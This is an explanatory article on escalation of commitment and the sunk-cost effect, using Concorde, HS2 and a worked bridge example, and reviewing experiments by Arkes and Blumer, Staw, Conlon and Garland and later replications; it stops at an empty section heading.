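# Escalation of commitment and sunk-cost lock-in in underestimated projects

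## What sunk costs and escalation of commitment are

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, and many of their best-known cases are large public projects. In these cases, a government approves a project on a cost estimate that proves far too low, learns the true cost once work is under way, and continues.

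The standard example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build together. The development estimate was then £150 million to £170 million. It rose to £280 million in July 1964 and £500 million by March 1967, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1967), the official record of the British Parliament. The commercial prospects were doubtful from early on. In March 1974 Tony Benn, the industry secretary, told the Commons that development would cost £1,070 million and that none of it would be recovered. His statement, in Hansard (1974), listed nine orders, all from British Airways and Air France. Three weeks later, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Thomas, an engineer and airline operator, argued that it would be wrong to cancel and have "nothing at all to show for the multi-million pounds" already spent. The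 two governments continued, and commercial flights began in 1976, three years late and after more than £1.3 billion had been spent, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a post on the British government's history blog. No other airline ever bought the aircraft.

### Three terms that are easily confused

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back, whatever they decide next. Britain's High Speed Two railway, under construction between London and Birmingham, shows how large sunk costs can be. The transport department and its company HS2 Ltd had spent £46.8 billion on it by the end of March 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026). That figure includes money for a northern phase that the government has cancelled. All of it is sunk except the salvage value, which is what the land,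 equipment and unfinished works would be worth if their owners sold them or found another use for them.

The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose two managers face the same future costs and prospects and differ only in how much they have already spent. If the one who has spent more is more likely to continue, the past spending explains the difference. An experimenter can arrange this comparison, but it is much harder to find in real projects, because a project on which more has been spent is usually also closer to completion and has less left to pay for.

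Escalation of commitment is a pattern of conduct, whatever its cause, and the sunk-cost effect is only one possible cause. Concorde's early history shows others, because the British and French governments had then spent very little. In June 1964 an adviser to Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home wrote in a secret note (now among the National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister*) that the rational course would probably be to drop the aircraft. Total spending would reach no more than £30 million to £50 million by the end of that year, and Britain could write off its half. The adviser nevertheless thought cancelling "would not be practical politics", because the French were determined to go ahead and the aircraft had become a symbol of modernisation.

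A Labour government took office that October and decided to withdraw, but the treaty made that difficult. By Benn's account in FlightGlobal, Harold Macmillan, prime minister when the project began, had insisted on a no-cancellation clause because he doubted that the French would keep going. The clause now bound the British, and a party that withdrew could face heavy penalties. *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the negotiations, describes the resulting argument that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In March 1969, the attorney general still saw a fifty-fifty chance of "unacceptable costs" if France sued. Benn, then minister of technology and MP for a Bristol constituency, reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people were building the aircraft, 8,000 of them in Bristol. Penalties, jobs and relations with France would all have weighed on ministers even if almost nothing had been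 spent.

### The rule that only the future counts

Economists' rule for such choices is to compare the costs and benefits still to come and ignore what has already been spent. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, applies this rule to officials: sunk costs "should not affect decisions about what to do next". Suppose a town council has spent £60 million on a bridge, needs another £50 million to complete it, and expects the finished bridge to be worth £70 million to the town.

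- Finish: £70 million − £50 million = a gain of £20 million from today.
- Stop: no gain and no further cost, if the half-built bridge is worth nothing.

The £60 million appears in neither line because the council can't recover it either way. The bridge is a bad investment overall, at £110 million for something worth £70 million. Stopping now would still leave the town £20 million worse off than finishing, because another £50 million would buy a bridge worth £70 million. If the cost to complete were £90 million, finishing would lose £20 million from today and the council should stop, even though it had spent the same £60 million.

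This is why continuing an over-budget project is not in itself an error. An overrun compares the total cost with an old forecast, and neither figure is relevant to the decision to continue. The Department for Transport reasoned this way about the first phase of High Speed Two. It set aside £23 billion already spent and counted about £11 billion of avoided remediation as a benefit, according to *HS2 now ‘very poor value for money’, says MPs’ report* (Railnews, 2024). An overrun is still evidence about the remaining cost, since builders who were badly wrong about the whole bridge may also be wrong about the last £50 million. Benn made proper use of such evidence in 1974, when he told the Commons that ministers added a precautionary sum to manufacturers' figures "in the light of past experience". His department assumed £220 million for a set of proposed improvements that the manufacturers had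 priced at £167 million, at slightly earlier prices.

The Treasury manual adds that an asset can be fully paid for and still have a cost, because its owner could sell it or use it for something else. If the council could sell the steel and the land for £30 million, stopping would leave it £10 million better off than finishing. The comparison should also include any cancellation costs, such as contract penalties or restoring the site.

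By 1974 Concorde was a much closer case on these terms than its reputation suggests. Benn's statement set out the net cost to British public funds over the next four years. Ending production at once would cost £80 million. Completing the 16 aircraft already authorised would cost £115 million if all but two found buyers, or £155 million with only the nine existing orders, and either way British Airways would have to invest a further £90 million. Stopping looked cheaper, but Lord Beswick, speaking for the government in the Lords, explained that the £80 million covered only contractual liabilities, redundancy pay and unemployment benefit. He cited a Bristol Polytechnic estimate of another £67 million in lost tax, benefits and knock-on effects around Bristol alone. Adding that brings the cost of stopping to £147 million, which is within the range for completing the aircraft, excluding the airline's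 investment. Nobody could say what France might also claim in damages if Britain stopped.

None of this arithmetic uses the £405 million that Britain had already spent on development. Lord Wynne-Jones, a chemist, stated the economist's rule almost word for word in the same debate, saying that Parliament should judge the economic advantage from that point on, "neglecting entirely what has been done in the past". Lord Thomas made a sunk-cost argument when he said he wanted something to show for the money, but he also made the sound point that going on might cost little because suppliers had already made the parts for the remaining aircraft. The debate is therefore good evidence that people argued from money already spent, but rather weak evidence that this argument decided the outcome.

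Some economists think the rule against considering sunk costs is too strict. *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs* (2013) reviews models in which a rational person takes past spending into account for reasons of information, reputation or constraint. A large past investment may indicate that someone had good private reasons for making it. A manager who changes course may look incompetent. A firm that has used up its budget may be unable to afford the alternative. These are real considerations, but each concerns future consequences, so they fit the rule better than they first appear to. In the reputational case, the manager avoids embarrassment at the expense of owners or taxpayers.

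### Progress decisions and utilization decisions

In an everyday example of the sunk-cost effect, someone buys a theatre ticket, receives a better invitation for the same evening, and goes to the play anyway because the ticket was expensive. Researchers call this a utilization decision, in which the buyer has already paid and chooses only whether to use something that carries no further charge. The sunk-cost effect can occur here without escalation, because the buyer spends no more money and nothing has to be failing.

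A progress decision is a choice between spending more on a project and losing it. The benefits depend on completion, and decision-makers usually have information about costs or demand that they lacked at the start. Concorde involved both progress decisions and decisions about use. Ministers had to decide whether to pay for more development and production. Once British Airways had its aircraft, it had to decide how much to fly them. It had already warned in 1974 that operating Concorde could worsen its results by many millions of pounds a year.

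Unfinished railways, power stations and airliners all involve progress decisions, which differ from the theatre ticket in two ways. Each new payment adds to the sunk cost, so if past spending does push people to continue, the next decision may be harder to get right than the last. Each payment should also reduce the cost to complete, which gives a good reason to continue that the ticket-holder doesn't have. An observer who sees a government pay a fifth instalment cannot tell from that alone whether the reason is the money already spent or the lower cost to complete. Findings about ticket-holders are therefore only indirect evidence about infrastructure.

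### How a low estimate leads to escalation

Suppose the council had approved the bridge on an estimate of £50 million. Since the bridge was worth £70 million, that promised a gain of £20 million. An accurate estimate of £110 million would have shown a loss of £40 million, and the council would have refused. By the time it learns the true cost, it has spent £60 million and needs £50 million more, so finishing again promises a gain of £20 million. Each decision was reasonable on the figures it had, but the town ends up £40 million poorer than if it had never begun. Earl Ferrers, who had some sympathy with the ministers facing this choice over Concorde, told the Lords that had anyone known the true cost at the outset, he did "not suppose the concept would ever have got off the ground".

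Inflation accounts for only part of the rise in Concorde's development estimate. In constant 1962 prices, the estimate rose from £150–170 million to £575 million by the end of 1973, roughly three and a half times the original, according to a written answer in Hansard from July 1974. Most of that real increase was known by January 1970, six years before the aircraft entered service. According to the same answer, officials had made no comparable early estimates of production costs, or of profits and losses on production. The original figure therefore left out a large part of the total cost.

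A low-balled estimate is a forecast set below what the forecasters expect, or have good reason to expect, so that a project wins approval. In Hansard (1969), Benn attributed the real increase partly to design changes and partly to under-estimation of the time and effort required, which is compatible with honest error. Denis Healey, the defence secretary who cancelled the TSR-2 military aircraft in 1965, made a harsher charge about that project. *TSR2*, a blog post by Fisher, a reporter, quotes him as saying that the manufacturers and the air force had understated the cost to get the government "on the hook". Healey was defending his own decision to cancel, so his word alone does not prove the accusation. Any understatement also failed to lock the government in, since it scrapped the aircraft. Escalation follows much the same pattern whatever the motive, because both honest and deliberate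 underestimates get a project started and are corrected only after the money has been spent.

Four mechanisms can then keep the project going, and they call for different responses. Reminding people to ignore sunk costs, for example, does nothing about a treaty penalty. First, people may continue because of the money already spent, since stopping turns it into an undeniable loss. Second, those who approved the project may continue in order to show that they chose well. This is known as self-justification, which the management scholar Barry Staw studied in a 1976 experiment. Third, finishing may make financial sense, even to a newcomer with no stake in the original choice, once the cost to complete has fallen far enough or if the cancellation cost is high. Fourth, cancelling may cause political damage through lost jobs, offended allies and public embarrassment. Ministers would face that damage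 at once, while the bill for continuing falls on taxpayers over many years.

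## How money already spent changes decisions in experiments

Experiments can show whether past spending changes what people choose, which political debates like the one over Concorde cannot. Psychologists give similar groups the same decision and vary how much each group has already paid. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reported ten such experiments, mostly with college students in Ohio and Oregon. The paper opens with another public project, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in the southern United States, whose funding Congress reviewed in 1981. Senator Denton said that ending it after an investment of $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer accepted that he may have had other motives but found it instructive that he chose this argument to defend the project.

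### The theatre experiment

One of Arkes and Blumer's experiments used real purchases. The first 60 people to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season paid the full $15, got $2 off or got $7 off, in an order randomised beforehand. The ticket seller told the discounted buyers that the theatre department was running a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, because partners would decide together whether to attend. They counted the colour-coded ticket stubs of the other 54 after each performance.

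Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Once they had their tickets, going to a play cost all of them the same, so Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to the price paid. Over the last five plays, six to nine months after the purchase, they found no significant difference between the groups.

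Assigning prices at random rules out the possibility that keener theatregoers had paid more. The statistical evidence is weak, though. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were significant only in one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in a single predicted direction. In the broader analysis of both halves of the season, price had no significant effect. The $7 discount also lowered attendance no more than the $2 discount did, although it left a much smaller sunk cost.

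In a large field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold households a water purification solution at different prices and found no evidence that paying more led households to use more of it. The solution keeps, however, so a household that left it in the cupboard wasted nothing, whereas someone who misses a play cannot use the ticket later.

### The unfinished aeroplane

Arkes and Blumer studied progress decisions, where continuing costs more money, using a scenario that later researchers have often reused. Students imagined running an airline that had invested $10 million in developing a plane invisible to conventional radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane.

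Another 60 students read a version in which the company had not yet started the project. An employee suggests spending its last $1 million of research funds on a radar-evading plane, but the same superior rival plane is already on sale. Ten of the 60 students (17%) agreed to spend the money.

The gap is very large, but the two versions differ in more than the sunk cost. For the same $1 million, students with an unfinished plane could end up with a $10 million plane, while those starting from nothing would get a $1 million plane that might well be inferior. To address this, Arkes and Blumer ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But this change also raised the future cost tenfold. No group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million without having paid for the earlier work, as a company might by taking over a rival's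 nearly finished project. So some of the gap could come from a sensible judgment that a plane is worth $1 million to finish but not $10 million to build. Still, it is striking that 85% went ahead, since the scenario gives little reason to think that a slow and uneconomical plane would earn back even $1 million.

Students also rated the project's chances more highly when money had already been spent on it. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the scenario and asked how likely the plane was to succeed financially, 76 students with an unfinished plane gave an average of 41%, and 82 students starting from nothing gave 34%. The researchers couldn't tell whether optimism led people to invest or the decision to invest made them optimistic. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since a plane that is 90% complete is more likely to be finished. If the rest is bias, it would be particularly harmful in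 a project that was underestimated from the start, because people would decide whether to continue using new forecasts that were also too favourable.

Howard Garland repeated the scenario in 1990 with five levels of past spending. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, report that participants' willingness to spend the rest of the budget rose linearly with the share already spent. A steady rise across five levels is harder to dismiss as an accident of wording than a difference between two versions. However, the experiment shares a weakness with the original, because higher past spending also meant that the project was closer to completion.

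### How a past loss can make a bad bet attractive

Arkes and Blumer explained their results with prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they had at the start, and become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it, so losing a first £20 hurts more than going from a £100 loss to a £120 loss. The theory expresses this as a value function, a curve that flattens as gains or losses grow. In a common version, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −λ × x^0.88, where λ is greater than 1 if losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

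Suppose someone has sunk £100 in a venture and can now spend £20 more for a 16% chance of getting £120 back. The expected return is £19.20, so the bet loses 80p on average. Now suppose this person still measures everything from the position before the first £100 went in. Ignoring for the moment any tendency to misjudge probabilities, the options look like this:

- Stop: a certain loss of £100. Since 100^0.88 is about 57.5, the value is −57.5λ.
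- Continue: an 84% chance of a £120 loss and a 16% chance of ending level. Since 120^0.88 is about 67.6, the value is 0.84 × −67.6λ, or −56.7λ.

Continuing feels slightly less bad, so the person invests. A further £20 of loss adds little pain to a loss of £100, while success would wipe out the whole of it. Someone who has written off the £100 and measures from today sees the same bet differently:

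- Stop: no gain and no loss, with a value of 0.
- Continue: a 16% chance of a £100 net gain and an 84% chance of a £20 loss. The value is 0.16 × 57.5 − 0.84 × 14.0λ, or 9.2 − 11.7λ.

That is negative even if losses weigh no more than gains, so this person declines. Both people face the same future costs and chances and differ only in their reference point. The comparison would be the same in millions of pounds, because multiplying every sum by a million multiplies every value by one common factor.

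However, the curve does not make people accept hopeless bets. Someone who cared only about the expected money would need at least a 16.7% chance of success to spend the £20. The person still measuring from the original position would accept anything above about 14.8%, while the person starting afresh would want at least 19.5%, and more if losses weigh extra. Much of the difference between these two people therefore comes from caution about new ventures. The curve alone would lead people to continue a losing project only if finishing was slightly worse than stopping. Concorde may have been such a case, on the figures ministers had in 1974. Decisions to continue projects with almost no prospect of recovery need another explanation.

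Part of the explanation may be what Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect, which the calculation leaves out. People give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves a chance, however remote, of avoiding it. Arkes and Blumer also cite McGlothlin, who found in a 1956 study of racetrack betting that long shots were most popular in the last race of the day. By then many bettors were behind, and a long shot was their remaining chance to break even.

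Arkes and Blumer argued that people dislike writing off an investment because they do not want to appear wasteful. They asked 89 students to imagine that they had bought two identical ready meals, one for $3 and the other for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 meal and only two chose the $3 meal. Throwing away the more expensive meal presumably seemed more wasteful, although they would be equally well off whichever they threw away.

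Money already spent can also lock people in by discouraging them from switching to a better alternative. In another scenario, a bankrupt competitor offers a printing company a press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than its existing one and costs about half as much to run. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) bought the press. When it had just spent $200,000 on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 (53%) did, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement. Some who refused explained that they already had a good new press that had cost a lot.

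### Money spent or nearness to completion

The airline in Arkes and Blumer's experiment had spent most of its money and nearly finished its plane. Conlon and Garland tested which of these facts mattered. They asked 582 business students to imagine a company with $10 million budgeted for a sonar-scrambling material for submarines. The company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and the project was 10%, 50% or 90% complete. The researchers used every combination, and gave some students no figure for spending, completion or both. They also told some students that a competitor's product was better and others that it was worse. The students then stated how likely they were to authorise the next $1 million.

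The average was 60% for projects that were 10% complete and 72% for those that were 90% complete. Past spending made no significant difference, with averages of 62% after $1 million, 68% after $5 million and 65% after $9 million. The competitor's product had the largest effect. Students gave an average of 77% when it was worse than theirs and 54% when it was better, so they did pay attention to the project's prospects.

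Sunk costs seemed to matter when Conlon and Garland asked about committing the whole of the remaining budget. The average likelihood rose from 37% among students who had spent $1 million to 60% among those who had spent $9 million. But students who had spent $9 million had only $1 million left to commit, while those who had spent $1 million would have to commit another $9 million. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 226 students, using the original plane scenario. Some students did not know the budget. For the rest, $9 million always remained, because the company had spent either $1 million out of $10 million or $9 million out of $18 million. The apparent sunk-cost effect disappeared, while the completion effect was larger than before. These are the average probabilities of authorising the next $1 million:

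| Already spent | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

Conlon and Garland suggested that finishing can replace profit as the goal and that people try harder as they approach it. They considered this no more rational than the sunk-cost effect. But a project that is 90% complete normally costs less to finish than one at an earlier stage, and the scenarios didn't state the remaining cost. Some of the completion effect could therefore come from students applying the economist's rule.

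Past spending may still have influenced the answers in the table. A company that has spent $9 million to get 10% of the way will need another $81 million if it continues at the same rate, while one that has spent $1 million to get as far will need another $9 million. Students who thought this through should have been much less willing to continue in the first case, yet their answers hardly differed. They may not have considered the implied future cost, or they may have noticed it but also felt that the larger sunk cost was a reason to continue. Conlon and Garland acknowledged that a project like the first might suggest "woeful mismanagement". Projects approved on low estimates are often in a milder version of this position, spending their budgets faster than they complete the work.

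An experiment can separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to completion only if participants know what finishing is worth. In *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project*, Boehne and Paese (2000) therefore described a property development and varied its sunk cost, its degree of completion and its expected sale price, which participants could use to work out whether finishing would be profitable. Boehne and Paese are among the researchers who argue that experimenters have often confused a completion effect with a sunk-cost effect.

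Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, analysed the responses of 340 participants and concluded that sunk costs and the need to complete each increased commitment. The effect of one also depended on the level of the other.

The distinction matters for large projects because the two effects would be strongest at different times. If past spending drives people to continue, an expensive project may be hard to stop while most of the work still lies ahead. A desire to finish would be strongest near the end, when the low remaining cost may justify finishing anyway. A low estimate makes a project look nearer to completion than it is. A team that has spent £9 million of a £10 million budget may report that it is 90% complete. If the true cost is £18 million, the project is only half complete, and the team will feel the desire to finish far too early.

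### Pooled results and the effect of economic training

Researchers have combined these experiments in meta-analyses, which estimate an average effect across many studies. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers 20 sunk-cost experiments and reports a large average effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. A later, broader meta-analysis used 98 effect sizes from research between 1976 and 2013 and separated progress decisions from utilization decisions.

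In this later analysis of progress decisions, people with high sunk costs were more willing to continue than people with low or no sunk costs, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If the answers are normally distributed, a typical person in the high-cost group is more willing to continue than about 67% of the low-cost group. The average effect for utilization decisions was 0.58 standard deviations, but the difference between the two types of decision was not statistically significant. Individual results varied widely, especially for progress decisions.

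The figure of 0.44 does not measure the effect of past spending alone, because in some of the experiments other influences, such as nearness to completion, changed along with the money spent. Surprisingly, those experiments reported somewhat smaller effects than better-controlled ones, though the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled research on a much wider range of possible causes of escalation and compared the theories behind them.

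In utilization decisions, the sunk-cost effect faded as time passed after the payment, much as it had in the second half of the theatre season. In progress decisions, it was strongest when a long time separated the first investment from the later choice. This would make long projects such as railways and power stations more prone to the effect. But people usually invest more effort and money as the years pass, so the stronger effect may partly reflect larger investments.

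The most surprising result is that economic training did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect. The researchers had expected it to help most in progress decisions, because people would recognise a business problem and apply what they had learned. However, their evidence on progress decisions included only three samples of non-students who were highly familiar with economic decision-making. One study they reviewed did find a benefit from training. Fennema and Perkins (2008) asked people whether to continue a property project, and business postgraduates and certified public accountants made better decisions than psychology students.

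Arkes and Blumer reported in 1985 that economics courses did not help students ignore sunk costs, but their test was weak. They asked students to imagine buying a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then discovering that both fell on the same weekend. In the scenario, the students expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could not return either ticket. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, 33% chose the more expensive Michigan trip, compared with 36% of 61 psychology students who had not studied economics.

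Another version of the question suggests that many students chose Michigan for reasons unrelated to sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer told a different group that they had won a free trip to either place, worth $100 for Michigan or $50 for Wisconsin. Of these 86 students, 44 (51%) chose Michigan, compared with 33 of 61 (54%) when the question was first asked about paid trips. Many students may have assumed that the more expensive trip would be better, despite what the scenario told them to expect. A lesson on sunk costs would not change that assumption, so the ski question cannot show that such lessons fail.

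### When past spending has no effect, or the opposite effect

In a few experiments, people ignored sunk costs or became more cautious because of them. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, designed a computer game in which players sailed between islands and dug for treasure. Sailing and digging both used up a limited budget. After reaching an island, players chose whether to keep digging or move on. If past spending influenced them, they would be expected to dig longer after an expensive voyage. Most players made the economically rational choice and ignored the cost of the voyage.

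This contradicts the aeroplane results less directly than it might seem to. Players in the game made repeated decisions and saw the consequences. They had no half-built object to abandon and no earlier judgement to defend, because leaving an island is a normal part of a treasure hunt. The result does show that people can treat sunk costs correctly when stopping is an ordinary move in the task.

In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) gave petroleum geologists scenarios about ventures that had already drilled between one and four dry wells. Heath (1995) reports that the geologists became less likely to invest as the sunk costs rose. Their expertise probably helped, but the type of bad news mattered too. A dry well adds to the sunk cost and is also strong evidence that the next one will be dry. Conlon and Garland cite the geologists as an example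 of people withdrawing when the evidence clearly points to poor future returns. A railway cost overrun is more ambiguous because it suggests that the remaining work will also cost more than planned, but passengers may need the line as much as ever.

Heath's work on how people budget in their heads offers another reason why past spending can make them stop. Someone who has set a limit for a purchase or project may refuse to go beyond it, even when the next payment would be worthwhile. A low estimate could then make a project easier to stop, because spending passes the limit sooner. This protection is weak if the people in charge can raise the limit, as the British and French governments repeatedly did for Concorde.

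### From student scenarios to large projects

Simple scenarios are useful for studying sunk costs because they remove the politics of cancellation. Unlike Concorde's ministers, a student deciding whether to finish the imaginary plane has no workforce to protect, treaty to honour or voters to face. When most students still choose to finish it, politics cannot be the reason. At best, the scenarios can show that money already spent pulls people towards finishing, and roughly which features of a project strengthen that pull.

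These experiments are much less useful for estimating the strength of the sunk-cost effect in a government or company. The 85% who chose to finish the plane are not an estimate of the share of failing projects that continue. Even small changes to the story affect the figure. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline in the third person instead of putting the student in charge, 37 of 58 (64%) chose to finish. Personal responsibility may account for that drop, although a similar change to the ski question made no significant difference.

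The scenarios also supply facts that real decision-makers often dispute. Students learn that the project is 90% complete and that the rival plane is better. Officials overseeing a troubled railway usually have a disputed estimate of the remaining cost, an uncertain passenger forecast, and contractors with an interest in reassuring them. They may continue because they believe a forecast that proves wrong, which is a different mistake from giving weight to money already spent. Experiments that hold the facts fixed reveal little about mistaken forecasts, which may be a common reason for continuing projects that began with a low estimate.

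It isn't clear whether real stakes would weaken or strengthen the effect. Ministers and executives have more time, expert advice and formal appraisals, which should help them ignore sunk costs, but they also have careers and reputations at risk. Conlon and Garland described their procedures as simple and "rather sterile", and doubted that their students felt much need to justify the original investment. They wanted the next experiments to include practising managers. In the meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes, non-students showed a smaller effect in progress decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Surveys and field studies produced larger effects than scenario experiments.

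Most of this research also concerns individuals deciding alone and once. A large project passes through committees, departments and sometimes several governments, and its budget is reviewed many times. A newly elected minister might count gains and losses only from the day they took office, and so not feel a predecessor's spending as a loss. Group discussion might reveal the flaw in a sunk-cost argument or make the argument seem respectable. In a more relevant experiment, groups of experienced officials would review a project with a stated cost to complete and an agreed forecast of benefits, and only the sum already spent would vary.

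## How responsibility and reputation keep decision-makers committed

A minister who inherits a troubled railway faces the same sunk cost and prospects as the minister who approved it. If only the newcomer would cancel it, the money already spent can't explain the difference. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, made this comparison in an experiment with 240 business students. The paper started the study of escalation as a subject in its own right, and its explanation, self-justification, is still the best known.

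### Staw's investment task

Each student played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company first put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the scenario, the student saw how both divisions had performed and divided another $20 million between them in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much of this new money went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

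He varied who made the first choice and whether it succeeded, which produced four conditions. Some students made the choice themselves after studying ten years of financial figures, while others learned that another executive had made it. Later figures showed either that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse.

In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. Staw inferred that they were defending their first decision. Unlike someone who inherited a bad choice, the person who made it can't drop it without admitting a mistake, and putting in more money leaves open the possibility that the choice will prove right. The first investment was $10 million in every condition, so the size of the sunk cost could not explain the result.

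### Attempts to repeat the result

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran the task again with closely matching materials and 400 people recruited online. These are the average sums, in millions of dollars out of a possible 20, that participants gave to the division chosen at the first stage:

| Later results of that division | Participant chose it | Another executive chose it |
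|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

As in Staw's 1976 study, participants gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less to the original division after bad results than after good ones, whereas Staw's students had given more. Responsibility added $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If participants were justifying their choices, responsibility should have added more after bad results, because someone whose choice has turned out well has nothing to defend. Even participants who were responsible for a failure gave most of the new money (58%) to the other division.

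The crucial part of Staw's result, the extra effect of combining responsibility with failure, was small even in the original study. Dhanda and colleagues calculated that it accounted for about 2% of the variation in his students' allocations, once the other effects were set aside. In the replication it accounted for 0.3%.

Other attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have gone no better. Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants in 2021, who invested more in the more promising projects, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications. The record lists a second attempt, from 2022, as mixed. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that Białek's use of a Polish translation may explain the failure. But Dhanda's participants also favoured the more promising division, so translation is unlikely to be the whole reason.

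Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only Staw's key condition, in which participants were responsible for a failure, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds and others split the money about equally. Without a group that had inherited the failure, the experiment could not show whether responsibility made a difference, but it did show that people responsible for a failing choice often do not pour money into it. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a test with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary for it.

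Self-justification also may not last long enough to explain escalation in large projects. In a 1977 experiment, Staw and Fox had students make three allocations in a row after a failure, and the escalation disappeared after the first. A government paying for a power station makes such decisions every year for a decade. If self-justification fades that quickly, something else must keep the government paying.

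### Defending a choice or still believing in it

Staw's method also does not separate responsibility from preference. Students who chose consumer products presumably saw something promising in the figures, while some of those told that a predecessor had chosen consumer products might have preferred industrial products. The first group may later give consumer products more money because the original case for them still seems sound. That would also explain why people in the 2025 replication favoured their own choice after good results as well as bad.

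Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, tried to separate the two with a card game based on poker. In the first of three experiments, 51 people at a German university played 100 rounds against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. At each stage, players could quit and keep their remaining points or pay to reveal another card. The price doubled each time, from 10 points to 160. In half the rounds, the computer had already made the first payments for the player.

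Players were more likely to keep paying when they had made the earlier payments themselves, even after accounting for their chances of losing the hand. This could still reflect preference, since players who had chosen to stay in a round presumably liked their cards. The next two experiments therefore measured how much players favoured the initial investment. Preference made them more likely to continue, but so did responsibility. Players even continued more often after their own choices than after an algorithm had chosen optimally for them, though the quality of their own choices can hardly have justified the difference.

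These experiments are better evidence for a responsibility effect than Staw's, because the players had real money at stake and the researchers could calculate whether continuing was wise. They also show that responsibility can help, since players who were not responsible for the earlier payments were more likely to give up on hands worth playing. A new minister may likewise be quicker to drop good projects as well as bad ones.

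The pooled evidence raises problems for both explanations. In their review of escalation research, Sleesman and colleagues found that preference had only a small effect, too small to account for the effect of responsibility. But as Doerflinger and colleagues point out, the review also found no more escalation in studies where participants made the first decision themselves than in studies that merely assigned it to them. If people escalate to defend their own judgement, a real decision should lead to more escalation than an imagined one.

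The effect of responsibility may also depend on the setting. In another part of their project, Dhanda and colleagues asked 568 people to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive in time. They did not reproduce an earlier finding that people held on to the bet more firmly when they had made it themselves. The earlier researchers had argued that people also persist because they expect to regret giving up, especially if they will learn later that they would have won. Dhanda and colleagues did not find that effect either.

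### Protecting self-image and protecting reputation

Staw later divided self-justification into internal and external forms, as Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti explain in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, where they summarize his 1981 review. Internal justification protects people's view of themselves as competent, while external justification protects their standing with others, such as an employer or voters. Keeping a project review confidential might therefore help an official who fears embarrassment, but it would not help one who cannot privately accept having been wrong.

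The 1976 experiment could not separate these motives. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), who adapted the task for a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, report that students in the responsible group wrote their names on every page of the case materials. They might have been protecting their self-respect or worrying about what the experimenter would think.

Fox and Staw designed a 1979 experiment to isolate the external motive. All participants played administrators whose policy was going badly. The researchers varied how secure the administrator's job was and how strongly others in the organisation had resisted the policy. Job insecurity and resistance make failure harder to admit but don't change the policy's prospects. Administrators with insecure jobs who had also faced stiff resistance committed the most money. This is fairly direct evidence that people escalate to protect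 their position, at least when they are playing a role.

The card game provides evidence for an internal motive. Its players worked alone at a computer, had no boss to satisfy and earned more by quitting bad hands, yet they still stuck to their own earlier choices more than to the computer's. The game doesn't fully separate internal from social motives, because people may imagine an audience and feel foolish even when nobody is watching.

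An audience can also make people more careful. Simonson and Nye found in 1992 that people who had to account for their decisions were less susceptible to the sunk-cost effect. Their participants were business students, many of whom had learned that ignoring sunk costs is the right answer. People who expect to explain themselves probably do what they think their audience will respect, which may be cutting a loss if they answer to an accountant or keeping a promise if they answer to a party conference.

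### Why an unbiased manager might hide a failure

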